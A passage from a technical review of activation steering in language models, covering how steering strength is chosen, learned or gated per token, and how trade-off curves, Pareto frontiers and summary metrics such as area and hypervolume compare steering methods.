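Many of the low CAA strengths probably belong to vectors that did not work at any strength. Every strength scored zero for these vectors, and the tie went to the lowest one in the grid, 0.1. If so, 0.1 should be more common on models where CAA performs worse, and it was. CAA's average score was about 0.31 on Llama (16 concepts at 0.1), 0.41 on Qwen (11 concepts) and 0.48 on Gemma (5 concepts).

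Eight of the 11 concepts at 0.1 on Qwen were also at 0.1 on Llama, compared with the three or four expected by chance. This overlap suggests that CAA fails on some of the same concepts in both models. That is a real difference between concepts, but it concerns whether the vectors work rather than how strong the steering should be.

A chosen strength can mean very little. For example, Xenos and colleagues passed several steering vectors for date-related programming terms on Qwen through the model's output matrix to see which words they promote. The vectors from CAA and RepE, another way of extracting a direction, had the same top three words: "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". None of these relates to dates. Yet the selected strengths were 0.9 for CAA and 0.1 for RepE.

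The two truthfulness folds test the same behavior, so differences between them show the noise more directly. On Llama, the strength for the PCA vectors was 0.5 on one fold and 0.1 on the other. On Gemma, the strength for Linear-AcT was 0.4 on one fold and 1.0 on the other, but the method raised the truthfulness score only from 79.5 to 81.6, so the score may change little with strength. If the strength for one behavior can differ by 0.4 or more between folds, a similar gap between two AxBench concepts is weak evidence that they need different strengths.

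The strengths chosen in AxBench are likely to be noisy because each choice rests on few prompts. In Jin and colleagues' results, scores for answers to different prompts about the same concept had a standard deviation of about 0.43. An average over five prompts would then have a standard error of about 0.19, which is likely larger than the difference in score between neighboring strengths near the peak.

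Three analyses would help separate real differences from noise:

- **Choose twice.** The researcher splits each concept's prompts in half, picks a strength on each half, and checks whether the two agree. Suppose the strengths picked on either half have a variance of 0.10 across concepts, and the difference between the halves has a variance of 0.16. Each half contributes its own noise to the difference, so the noise variance is 0.08. Only 0.02, a fifth of the spread, comes from the concepts.
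- **Swap the strengths.** The researcher gives each concept the strength chosen for another concept and scores both versions on new prompts. If the scores hardly fall, tuning has found nothing specific to each concept. This measures the benefit directly, whereas strengths can differ a lot on a flat curve without affecting the score.
- **Report a range.** For each concept, the researcher lists every strength whose score is statistically indistinguishable from the best. If 0.6 falls within the range for 45 of 50 concepts, a shared 0.6 is a reasonable choice. With very few prompts the ranges will be wide, so this analysis can show that the data fail to rule out a shared value but not that the concepts are alike.

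### Learning the coefficient together with the vector

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the sweep by training the coefficient α as well as the vector v. They learn the vector by gradient descent on example answers that show the concept, rather than computing it as a difference of means. Earlier methods of this kind trained only the vector and chose the coefficient afterwards. With Bao and colleagues' method, each concept still gets its own coefficient, but nobody has to generate and score answers to find it.

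The difficulty is that α and v multiply each other. One training step changes the push αv by

Δ(αv) = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

If α is tiny, changes to v have almost no effect, and if it is huge, a small change to v can destabilize the model. Bao and colleagues require all three terms to stay at a moderate size as the model's width n (the number of entries in an activation) grows. This holds when the learning rate for α scales as √n and the learning rate for v scales as 1/√n. The starting value of α also grows with √n, while the starting length of v doesn't depend on n.

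For example, if the width n is 2,500, √n is 50. With both initial size settings at 1, v starts with a length of about 1 and α starts at 50, so the initial push has a length of about 50. Under the theory's assumption that activation entries have roughly constant size, the activation's length is also about 50 if its entries are around 1. Training therefore starts with a push about as long as the activation, then adjusts it for each concept.

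Their second change is to steer only a few prompt tokens, such as the first two and the last two, and none of the generated tokens. The table gives AxBench scores for vectors trained to reproduce the example answers.

| How the coefficient was set, and where the vector was added | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected after training, all tokens | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
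| Learned, all tokens | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Learned, a few prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |

With another training objective, which also uses answers without the concept, learning the coefficient helped on two models and made almost no difference on the third (0.886 against 0.892). Across both objectives, learned coefficients were about as good as selected ones or better. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficient. The vectors with selected coefficients were trained with randomly sampled strengths, so training the vector and coefficient together may also have found better directions.

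Learning the coefficient still requires some tuning. The team had to choose learning rates and starting sizes by grid search, and found the results highly sensitive to them. They ran this search once for each model and layer, using three concepts, and applied the settings to all the other concepts. The search therefore resembles global tuning, although training still learns a separate coefficient for each concept.

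The example answers also determine the steering strength. For each concept, AxBench provides 72 answers written by GPT-4o-mini, and training finds the coefficient that best reproduces them. If those answers force the concept in too heavily, answers steered with the learned coefficient will too.

A learned coefficient also doesn't protect abilities that the examples don't cover. On a short version of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, the unsteered Gemma 2 2B scored 79.0%. With learned coefficients, it scored 10.7% when steered at every token and 50.5% when steered at a few prompt tokens. Bao and colleagues also lowered the coefficients for steering at every token to 80% and 50% of their learned values, but this did not remove the trade-off between benchmark accuracy and resistance to prompts that try to suppress the concept. The choice of which tokens to steer mattered more here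 than fine adjustment of the strength.

### Letting the coefficient follow the input

The best coefficient can also vary with the context, as the simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* predicts. For behaviors that an operator wants to remove, such as toxicity, most text needs no steering at all. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, therefore attach a gate to each steered layer. The gate outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for every token, and with an ordinary steering vector the update becomes

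h ← h + g(h)·λ·v

where λ is a global strength. With λ = 2, a token with a gate value of 0.9 gets a coefficient of 1.8, and a token with a gate value of 0.05 gets 0.1.

The gate is a logistic classifier trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Individual tokens had no toxicity labels, so the team trained the classifier on activations averaged over each sentence, then applied it to single tokens during generation. Before training, they compressed the averages to five dimensions, because with thousands of dimensions and only 64 sentences, a classifier can separate almost any two groups by chance.

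They tested the gate with CAA and two other steering methods on three small models, sweeping λ from 0 to 10 for each method. The table shows the lowest toxicity score each method reached while perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) rose by no more than 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 3%.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
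| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

Adding the gate lowered toxicity further for all three steering methods on all three models. The gate did not always beat other methods that adjust steering to the input. On the larger Qwen model, CAST, which turns steering fully on or off depending on the input, reached 11.1% toxicity. That was lower than the gate achieved with two of the three steering methods, but not lower than it achieved with CAA.

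These tests suit a gate well because Wikipedia sentences and exam questions are rarely toxic. The gate stays nearly closed on them, so the operator can raise λ without much damage to either quality score. In AxBench, the aim is to add a concept to answers about something else. The gate would help less there because the prompt contains no sign of the concept for a classifier to detect.

The operator must also still set λ, and the gate depends on the classifier. If a layer's activations don't separate the two kinds of text, the gate stays around 0.5 and every token gets about half the full strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that steering then becomes uniform again, which limits the harm from a bad classifier.

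They also trained the gate and the steering function together. With nothing in the training objective to discourage unnecessary steering, the gate learned to stay fully open for every token. Adding a penalty for changing the activations of harmless sentences solved this. The joint version did better than the separately trained gate on Gemma but not on the larger Qwen model.

### Between one value and many

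**A global value in normalized units** is the simplest compromise. When strength is expressed as a fraction of activation length, a shared value of 0.6 is within one grid step of the chosen CCS strength for 37 of 50 AxBench concepts on Llama, 32 on Qwen and 31 on Gemma. For CAA, the counts are 16, 9 and 13. A shared value therefore looks more promising for CCS, but the counts don't measure how much score is lost by using one. That loss could be small for CAA too if its score changes little with strength.

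**Shrinkage** uses each concept's own sweep but trusts it only as far as the data allow. Statisticians use it when they have many noisy estimates of similar quantities. Applied to steering, it would move each concept's chosen coefficient towards the average for all concepts:

α(shrunk) = w × α(concept) + (1 − w) × α(average)

w = (real variance) / (real variance + noise variance)

In the split-half example, the real variance was 0.02 and the noise variance was 0.08. If using all the prompts rather than half of them cuts the noise variance to 0.04, w is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.04), or one third. A concept whose chosen strength is 0.9, when the average across concepts is 0.6, would then get a strength of 0.7. As the number of prompts grows, w approaches 1 and the concept's strength approaches its own chosen value.

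Averaging two coefficients can produce a value that is worse than either if the score curve has two peaks. Averaging the scores is safer. At each coefficient, the researcher takes a weighted average of the concept's score and the mean score for all concepts, with the weight set on tuning data, and picks the coefficient with the highest result. If a concept scores zero at every coefficient, the choice then depends on the other concepts' scores instead of defaulting to the lowest coefficient in the grid.

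**Reporting both results and the gap between them** suits papers that compare methods. The researcher chooses the per-concept values using tuning prompts and the shared value using other concepts, then scores both on the same test prompts. A similar gap for the two internal settings of CCS was 0.14 to 0.19 on AxBench, but only 0.4 points out of 100 for truthfulness on Llama. Xenos and colleagues chose the coefficient separately in every case, so the gap for the coefficient is unknown.

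Tuning the strength for each concept can also give worse results than using one shared value. Suppose every concept has a true score of 1.0 at a strength of 0.6, and 0.9 at strengths of 0.4 and 0.8. If a researcher compares the three strengths on five prompts per concept, and each average has an independent standard error of 0.19, they will pick 0.6 only about half the time. The tuned strengths will average about 0.95 on new prompts, while a shared strength of 0.6 will average 1.0. The researcher should use the shared value or collect more prompts before tuning each concept.

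## What does a whole trade-off curve show that one point hides?

A trade-off curve shows how much of the behavior a steering method produces at every level of quality. A single point shows this only at the level the researcher chose, and the ranking of two methods can reverse at another level.

### From a sweep to a curve

A researcher draws the curve by plotting one point for each coefficient in the sweep, with quality on the horizontal axis and behavior on the vertical axis, and joining the points in order of coefficient. Points further up and to the right are better. The curve usually starts at the bottom right with the unsteered model and moves up and to the left as the coefficient grows. If very large coefficients reduce both scores, the curve turns down and to the left.

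A trade-off curve plots behavior against quality, so the coefficient's units don't affect it. Doubling the length of a steering vector and halving every coefficient produces the same text and therefore the same curve. Methods with different kinds of strength setting can also share one plot. Xenos and colleagues plot additive methods together with Linear-AcT, whose setting is a blending proportion, and Angular Steering, whose setting is an angle. A paper should still print the coefficient next to each point, because readers need it to reproduce the result.

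One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the points that no other point dominates. For example, method A from the earlier sweep could have a competitor, method B, that steers the same model:

| Setting | A: quality | A: behavior | B: quality | B: behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 95 | 10 | 95 | 10 |
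| Weakest | 92 | 30 | 94 | 40 |
| Second | 84 | 60 | 90 | 55 |
| Third | 70 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Strongest | 40 | 85 | 60 | 62 |

Each method's five points all lie on its own frontier, because every gain in behavior lowers quality. When both methods are plotted together, three of the ten points are no longer on the frontier. B's weakest setting dominates A's weakest, with 2 more points of quality and 10 more of behavior. A's second setting dominates B's third, with the same behavior score and higher quality, and A's third setting dominates B's strongest.

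### Either method can win

If we join the tested points with straight lines, the two curves cross at a quality of about 84.6 and a behavior score of about 57.7. B is better when the user needs higher quality than that, and A is better otherwise.

If a paper reports only one point per method, either A or B could come out ahead, depending on how the points are chosen. With a quality floor of 90, A scores 30 for behavior and B scores 55. With a floor of 70, A scores 80 and B scores 60. Comparing each method's highest harmonic mean also favors A, by 74.7 to 68.6. All three results are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that the ranking depends on the quality required.

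The reversal for personality traits at a quality floor of 90 also appears in Xenos and colleagues' curves, where Linear-AcT and CCS cross. Linear-AcT was above CCS in a narrow band of very high quality and moderate trait expression, and below it almost everywhere else. For emotions, the CCS curve stayed above those of CAA, PCA and RepE, so CCS would have ranked above them at any quality level.

The emotion curves also distinguish methods that preserve quality while steering from methods that barely steer. SEA, which edits activations using patterns from positive and negative examples, stayed in the high-quality corner of the plot, but on Llama it raised the emotion score only from 16.5 to 17.7.

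### Holding one score equal

A researcher can compare methods by holding one score equal and comparing the other. For methods A and B, straight lines between the tested points give:

| Held equal | Compared | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of 90 | behavior | 37.5 | 55 |
| Quality of 70 | behavior | 80 | 61 |
| Behavior of 40 | quality | 89.3 | 94 |
| Behavior of 60 | quality | 84 | 80 |
| Behavior of 70 | quality | 77 | not reached |

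The last row should stay in the table even though B has no value there, because it shows that B can't produce that much of the behavior at any tested strength.

Comparing methods at equal quality on the interpolated curve also avoids an artifact of coarse grids. With a quality floor of 85, the tested points give A a behavior score of 30 and B a score of 55. Interpolating to a quality of exactly 85 gives scores of 56.3 and 57.5. Nearly all of the 25-point gap arises because A's sweep has no point with quality between 84 and 92.

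Interpolated values are estimates, so the researcher should run the model at an intermediate coefficient when the result matters. An operator can, however, get average scores on the straight line by mixing two settings. Steering half the answers at A's weakest setting and half at its second setting would give average scores of 88 for quality and 45 for behavior, halfway between the two points.

### Matching the intervention instead of the output

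Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compare steering methods at the same average concept score. This score is the cosine of the angle between an activation and the steering vector, so it is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. For each method with a single global strength, they use binary search to find the strength that gives a chosen average score. They then compare perplexity on Wikipedia text, MMLU accuracy and success at steering truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity in seven models.

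This matching let them separate the effect of turning an activation from the effect of lengthening it. Suppose an activation of length 100 is at right angles to the steering vector. To reach a concept score of γ, the added vector needs a length of

100γ / √(1 − γ²)

For γ = 0.7, the added vector has a length of 98, and the activation's length grows from 100 to 140. A rotation reaches the same concept score without changing the activation's length.

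At high concept scores, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did. To test whether the activations' length was responsible, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed concept score and then stretched them by different amounts. The table compares no stretching with a 20% stretch. It gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's and task gain in percentage points.

| Concept score | Perplexity, no stretch | Perplexity, 20% stretch | Task gain, no stretch | Task gain, 20% stretch |
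|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a concept score of 0.1, stretching made both results slightly worse. At 0.7, it improved both and cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, the improvement the paper's introduction highlights. Comparing results at only one of these levels would give a misleading answer about whether stretching helps.

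Comparing the rows also shows that a concept score of 0.7 is a poor target. With or without stretching, a score of 0.3 gives a larger task gain with a tiny fraction of the perplexity. Stretching makes almost no difference at 0.3. Among the settings that could be worth using, it helps most clearly at 0.5, where perplexity is still more than six times the unsteered level. These figures are averages, and perplexity rose much more than average in the 70-billion-parameter model, so smaller models may tolerate somewhat stronger steering.

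Equal concept scores don't guarantee equal behavior, because the score measures the activation's direction, not what the model writes. Two methods with the same average score can also distribute it differently across tokens. One might give every token 0.5, while the other gives half the tokens 0.3 and half 0.7. If damage to single tokens grows as steeply as perplexity does in the table, the second method would do far more harm.

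Aparin and Gaintseva found that methods that calculate a separate strength for every token hit the target almost exactly, while the results of methods with one global strength were scattered widely around it. Two methods that preserved activation length and had the same average concept score also differed greatly in perplexity at high scores. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this difference to how the scores varied between tokens.

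### Averaging curves over concepts

Studies usually draw one curve for many concepts. The researcher can average the behavior and quality scores over all concepts at each coefficient, or average the behavior scores that the concepts reach at each quality level. The two curves can differ a lot if concepts need different coefficients.

In the earlier example of a formal tone and references to dog training, the scores at two strengths might be:

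| Strength | Formal tone: quality, behavior | Dog training: quality, behavior | Average: quality, behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90, 80 | 95, 5 | 92.5, 42.5 |
| 0.7 | 20, 30 | 90, 80 | 55, 55 |

Both concepts reach a behavior score of 80 at a quality of 90, so averaging their behavior scores at that quality gives 80. The curve that averages at each steering strength never rises above a behavior score of 55.

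The fixed-coefficient average describes the results an operator will get by using one coefficient for every concept. If the operator tunes each concept separately, the fixed-quality average is the relevant one. When a paper tunes each concept but plots the fixed-coefficient average, its curve doesn't match its results table.

The emotion results of Xenos and colleagues show this mismatch. PCA's averaged curve is well below CAA's, yet PCA has the higher tuned score on Llama (64.7 against 58.6) and Qwen (63.1 against 61.9). On Gemma, the third model, CAA leads by 78.9 to 77.5. Xenos and colleagues explain that PCA's best strength varies more across the seven emotions, so PCA gains more from tuning each emotion separately. This is plausible, but readers can't check it because the paper lists the selected strengths only for AxBench and truthfulness.

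To draw the fixed-quality average, a researcher sets a quality floor, finds each concept's highest behavior score among the coefficients that meet that floor, and averages these scores. Repeating this at many floors gives the whole curve. The earlier table shows such a curve as gains at quality floors from 50 to 90. Because this method picks a coefficient for each concept at each floor, it needs separate tuning and test prompts to avoid selection bias. The fixed-coefficient average does not have this bias because it uses no such selection.

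### What other published curves show

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues plotted the average concept score against the average instruct score as the steering factor changed. The trained method ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any instruct score, in both the earlier and later layers. Its lead over the other steering methods therefore didn't depend on how much relevance to the instruction a user would give up. But these curves average over concepts at each factor, while the benchmark's main scores use a separate factor for each concept.

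In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used trade-off curves to test a way of repairing steered activations. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, on one billion activations. After adding the steering vector to an activation, they added noise and had the diffusion model remove it. This moved the activation closer to values the language model normally produces, while keeping most of the effect of steering.

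The repair gave a better trade-off between concept score and fluency with sparse-autoencoder features on Llama 3.1 8B. It also improved the curves for three persona traits. In a test on sentiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the language model judge with a sentiment classifier and measured fluency by how probable the text was under the language model. The repair improved this curve too, so the benefit is unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge.

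For an evil persona, steering alone scored 34 out of 100 for fluency at a coefficient of 2, and steering with the repair scored the same at a coefficient of 3. Comparing the two at one coefficient would have mixed the effect of the repair with a difference in fluency. A score of 34 is low, though, and the example answers at that level are hard to follow. The whole curve lets a user check whether the repair helps at more acceptable levels of fluency.

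Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, compare methods at matched coefficients, matched behavior and matched quality. They steer diffusion language models, which generate text by refining all positions together over many steps. A uniform schedule steers equally at every step, while their adaptive schedule steers most at the steps where an attribute, such as topic or sentiment, is forming. The behavior score is a classifier's confidence that the text has the attribute. The quality score is perplexity for three models and a judge's fluency rating for the fourth.

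| Held equal | Result counted | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | adaptive has equal or better quality | 97.5% |
| Classifier confidence | adaptive has better quality | 82.2% |
| Quality | adaptive has higher confidence | 46.7% |

The comparison at equal coefficients favors the adaptive schedule, which multiplies the coefficient by a weight between 0 and 1 at each step. The same coefficient therefore gives less steering in total and should do less damage.

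The other two rows are harder to reconcile. If the adaptive curve were clearly above the uniform curve everywhere, the adaptive schedule should win about as often at matched quality as at matched confidence. Zhou and colleagues take the 46.7% as confirmation that the extra damage from uniform steering doesn't buy stronger steering. One possible explanation is that confidence plateaus at high coefficients, so ties and tiny differences decide many comparisons. We can't tell from win percentages, because a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of 10. The size of the gap between the curves would be more informative.

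Readers can tell from the selected operating points when they need the full curves. Zhou and colleagues chose the coefficient with the highest confidence among those that met limits on perplexity and fluency. The table shows averages over three attributes for two small models. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Uniform: confidence | Uniform: perplexity | Adaptive: confidence | Adaptive: perplexity |
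|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 86.3 | 89.1% | 59.7 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 83.8 | 89.1% | 48.9 |

On MDLM, the confidences are almost equal, so the adaptive schedule's lower perplexity is a clear advantage. On SEDD, each schedule is better on one measure, and the two points don't show which would have lower perplexity at a confidence of 93%. The paper's appendix gives the full curves and lists the selected coefficients with the scores for each task. The main text plots confidence and perplexity separately against the coefficient, so a reader has to combine the two plots to see the trade-off.

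### Uncertainty on both axes

Quality and behavior are both averages over a limited number of prompts, so each point needs error bars in both directions. Errors in quality matter most where the curve is steep. Near a quality of 90, method A gains 3.75 points of behavior for every point of quality lost. Suppose the standard errors are 3 points for behavior and 2 points for quality. The quality error alone then shifts behavior at a matched quality by 7.5 points. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(3² + 7.5²), or about 8 points, but a plot with only vertical error bars would show 3.

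Luo and colleagues add 95% confidence intervals to their curves with a bootstrap. To compare two methods at a chosen quality level, a bootstrap could work as follows:

1. Resample the prompts with replacement. Keep all the answers to a prompt together, including those for both methods and every coefficient.
2. Recalculate the average scores and redraw both curves.
3. Read the behavior score from each curve at the chosen quality level and record the difference.
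4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

A confidence interval on the difference between the two methods shows whether the gap is larger than the noise. Checking whether their separate error bars overlap is a poor substitute, because both methods were run on the same prompts and some of their errors cancel in the difference.

For a single operating point, an ellipse is more informative than two separate bars because it also shows whether the errors are correlated. For example, samples of answers with unusually strong behavior may also have unusually low quality. If m is the pair of average scores and S is the covariance matrix of those averages, the approximate 95% ellipse consists of the points x where

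(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m) = 5.99

Two separate 95% bars mark out a box that contains the true point only about 90% of the time when the errors are independent.

### Noisy frontiers look too good

A Pareto frontier built from noisy scores is biased upward, because points that score too high by chance are more likely to be on it. Suppose five coefficients all have a true quality of 80 and a true behavior score of 60, with independent standard errors of 3 on both axes. On average, the highest measured behavior score will be about 63.5 and the highest measured quality about 83.5. An average of 2.3 of the five points will be on the frontier, and the frontier will tend to be above and to the right of the true point.

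Testing more settings increases this bias, as it does for a single selected score. The researcher can avoid it by finding the frontier on tuning prompts, then measuring those same settings on test prompts and plotting all of them, even if some now dominate others. Plotting every coefficient in the sweep also avoids the bias, because the researcher doesn't discard any points.

### What two axes leave out

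The quality axis shows only the damage that its score measures. In the AxBench plots of Xenos and colleagues, quality means fluency alone, and Linear-AcT rises above CCS in part of the high-fluency range. Measuring only fluency could mislead readers. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a math question about quarterly profits, and Linear-AcT produced a paragraph about accountability and society. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance to the question, so it looks like successful steering on a plot of concept against fluency.

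Combining several quality scores on one axis can also hide information. For personality traits and emotions, the paper's text defines the quality axis as the mean of fluency and adherence to the prompt, but its figure captions define it as the minimum. An answer with a fluency of 95 and an adherence of 55 scores 75 by the mean and 55 by the minimum. Plotting each quality score separately would show which kind of damage limits the method.

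Most trade-off plots also leave out how much computation each method needs. The diffusion model that Luo and colleagues use with Llama 3.1 8B has 3.4 billion parameters and runs for 20 steps on each activation. If it is used on every generated token, it needs roughly eight times as much computation as the language model. An operator might prefer a method with a slightly worse curve that needs much less computation.

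An operator still has to choose a coefficient from the curve. With method A, raising the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the behavior score by 20 points and lowers the quality score by 14. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the text will be used.

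## Can a trade-off curve be reduced to one number?

Researchers can summarize a trade-off curve in one number, but each summary weights some parts of the curve more than others. Because the curves of methods A and B cross, the choice of summary can determine which method ranks higher.

### Six kinds of summary

In the formulas below, b is the behavior score, q is the quality score and α is the coefficient.

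**Area under behavior as a function of quality.** The researcher chooses a range of quality from q₁ to q₂ and measures the area under the trade-off curve. Dividing by the width of the range turns the area into an average behavior score:

average b = ∫ b(q) dq / (q₂ − q₁)

This rewards a method that produces a lot of the behavior at every quality level in the range.

**Area under behavior as a function of the coefficient.** This is the same integral, taken over α. The area is large when the behavior score rises early in the sweep and stays high, even if the text has collapsed. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports scores for a difference-of-means vector on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Between factors of 0.2 and 0.4, the concept score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, while a combined score for fluency and relevance fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a factor of 4, the combined score was 0.04 and the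 concept score was still rising. If a researcher integrated the concept score from 0 to 4, nine-tenths of the range would lie above 0.4, where the text was already poor.

**Hypervolume.** This measure comes from optimization with several goals. The researcher picks a reference point r with low scores and draws a rectangle from r to each operating point. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together:

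HV = area of the union of [r_q, qᵢ] × [r_b, bᵢ] over all points i

With three scores, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. Hypervolume is larger when the set of operating points covers many different trade-offs.

**Slope.** Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, fitted a straight line to the behavior score at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and called its slope steerability. Their behavior score was the average difference between the model's raw scores for two opposed answers. The least-squares slope is

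s = Σ(αₖ − ᾱ)(bₖ − b̄) / Σ(αₖ − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ and b̄ are averages over the sweep. With those seven coefficients, the formula reduces to Σαₖbₖ / 7. The scores at ±1.5 therefore count three times as much as those at ±0.5, and the unsteered score doesn't count at all. The slope rewards a large change in behavior per unit of coefficient.

**Behavior at a fixed quality.** The researcher reads the behavior b from the curve at one quality level, so the result depends only on performance at that level.

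The **width of the usable range** is how far the coefficient can vary while the output meets both a quality floor and a minimum behavior score. This measure favors methods that still work when the operator sets the coefficient slightly wrong.

The table gives these summaries for methods A and B, calculated by drawing straight lines between the tested points. B's five coefficients are assumed to match A's, which run from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2.

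| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average behavior over quality 80–95 | 44.8 | **52.7** |
| Average behavior over quality 40–95 | **70.5** | 59.1 |
| Average behavior over coefficients 0–0.8 | **54.4** | 47.8 |
| Hypervolume from (80, 0) | 510 | **720** |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | **6,910** | 5,640 |
| Slope | **100** | 62 |
| Behavior at a quality of 80 | **65.7** | 60 |
| Width with quality ≥ 75 and behavior ≥ 50 | 0.20 | **0.32** |

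### The range decides the winner

The first two rows use the same curves and the same formula. To get A's average over quality 80–95, the researcher adds up three trapezoids, each as wide as a stretch of quality and as high as the average behavior there:

- from 95 to 92: 3 × 20 = 60
- from 92 to 84: 8 × 45 = 360
- from 84 to 80: 4 × 62.9 = 251

The total is 671, and dividing by 15 gives 44.8. For B, the total is 25 + 190 + 575 = 790, and dividing by 15 gives 52.7.

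Extending the quality range down to 40 adds a long stretch where A leads by about 20 points. The ranking changes when the lower limit passes about 70.3. At that limit the two averages are equal, although B leads by 23 points at a quality of 94 and A leads by 19 at 70.3. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026), a statistical study of how effects vary with dose, proves that comparing areas detects only the average difference between two curves, so curves with very different shapes can have the same area. Two different continuous curves with equal areas must cross.

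The reference point has the same effect on hypervolume. According to *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025), researchers usually place it slightly below the worst possible value on every score. For scores from 0 to 100, that is close to (0, 0). Measured from that point, almost half of A's hypervolume comes from quality levels below 40, where few people would want the text.

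### Other choices that move an area

The area and the slope depend on the units of the coefficient. If a researcher halves the length of A's vector and doubles every coefficient, the text stays the same, but the area doubles from 43.5 to 87 and the slope halves from 100 to 50. Dividing the area by the width of the sweep gives an average that doesn't depend on the units, but it still depends on where the sweep stops. A's average would be 32.5 if its sweep ended at 0.4. The usable range can be reported without units as the ratio of its highest to its lowest coefficient, which is about 1.6 for A and 1.95 for B.

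The area under a trade-off curve depends on how the strengths are spaced along the axis. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) swept sparse-autoencoder features at seven strengths from 0.4 to 60. On a linear axis, the step from 20 to 60 covers 67% of the range, so the last two scores would largely determine the area. On a logarithmic axis, the same step covers only 22%. The paper did not report areas, but picked the best strength for each concept.

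Coarse grids also distort areas over quality. Without the setting at a quality of 84, the curve would run straight from a quality of 92 to 70, and A's average over quality 80–95 would drop from 44.8 to 38.9. Hypervolume is even more sensitive to gaps because it leaves out the area gained by drawing lines between tested points. Adding a setting halfway along one of A's lines, with a quality of 88 and a behavior score of 45, would raise A's hypervolume by 60, measured from the reference point (80, 0), although the curve would be the same. Methods should therefore have equally fine sweeps if their hypervolumes are to be compared.

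Noise can make quality rise briefly as the coefficient grows, so the curve doubles back. Suppose three successive points have qualities of 90, 88 and 89 and behavior scores of 30, 40 and 50. If the trapezoid rule is applied in order of coefficient, it adds 70 for the first segment and subtracts 45 for the second, where quality rises. The area under the curve also includes settings past the peak in behavior, which no operator would use.

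Both problems disappear if the researcher replaces b(q) with the highest behavior score among settings with quality of at least q. But taking the highest score brings back selection bias unless the researcher scores the chosen settings on separate test prompts.

**Missing regions.** B has no tested setting with a quality below 60. Its average of 59.1 over quality 40–95 uses a behavior score of 62 for this range, because an operator who accepts a quality of 50 can also use a setting with a quality of 60. Counting the range as zero would lower the average to 36.5. Averaging only over quality 60–95 would give 63.1 for A and 57.4 for B.

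Such gaps can be deliberate. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model towards seven kinds of question and joins the points of a curve only where the score for fluency and format is above 4.0. This makes the plot easier to read, but the areas under the joined parts would cover a different range for each kind of question.

**Scales with unequal steps.** When a judge scores fluency, the step from 0 to 1 may represent a much bigger change in the text than the step from 1 to 2. Stretching part of the scale doesn't affect which points dominate others, but it changes the area under the curve. Over quality 60–95, A has the larger area, 63.1 to B's 57.4. If each quality point above 80 counted as three, B would have the larger area, 55.2 to 54.6. Switching from perplexity to its logarithm has the same kind of effect.

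### What steering papers report

*Angular Steering* averages perplexity over all the settings it tests, which is close to taking the area under a curve. It rotates activations around a circle in 10-degree steps and reports the mean, maximum and minimum perplexity of the generated text, as measured by the unsteered model, along with the average change between neighboring angles. Angles suit this kind of average because they have a natural range and the same units for every model.

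The paper compares its own fixed plane of rotation with the plane through the activation and the steering vector, in which ordinary addition works. The results for Llama 3.2 3B were:

| Perplexity | Fixed plane | Activation's plane |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over angles | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Maximum | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Average change between neighboring angles | 0.9 | 2.8 |

If lower is better, the mean and the maximum rank the planes in opposite orders. The fixed plane had the lower mean on five of the six models and the lower maximum on all six, but the activation's plane had the lower minimum on all six. The maximum and the change between angles are the most useful of these numbers for someone worried about choosing a bad angle.

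The mean is hard to interpret because low perplexity doesn't always indicate good text. Repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is predictable, and the unsteered Llama model's answers had a perplexity of 15.0, higher than either mean. Harmful answers also had lower perplexity than refusals, so averaging over the circle mixes the quality of the text with how often the model complied.

Steering research rarely reports the area under a curve. The clearest example is a ratio that *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) rebuilt from an earlier paper. The ratio divides the effect of steering in an agent, a model that works in several steps with tools, by the effect of the same steering in ordinary chat. One version uses the effects at a single coefficient, and the other uses the area under each effect curve over a range of coefficients.

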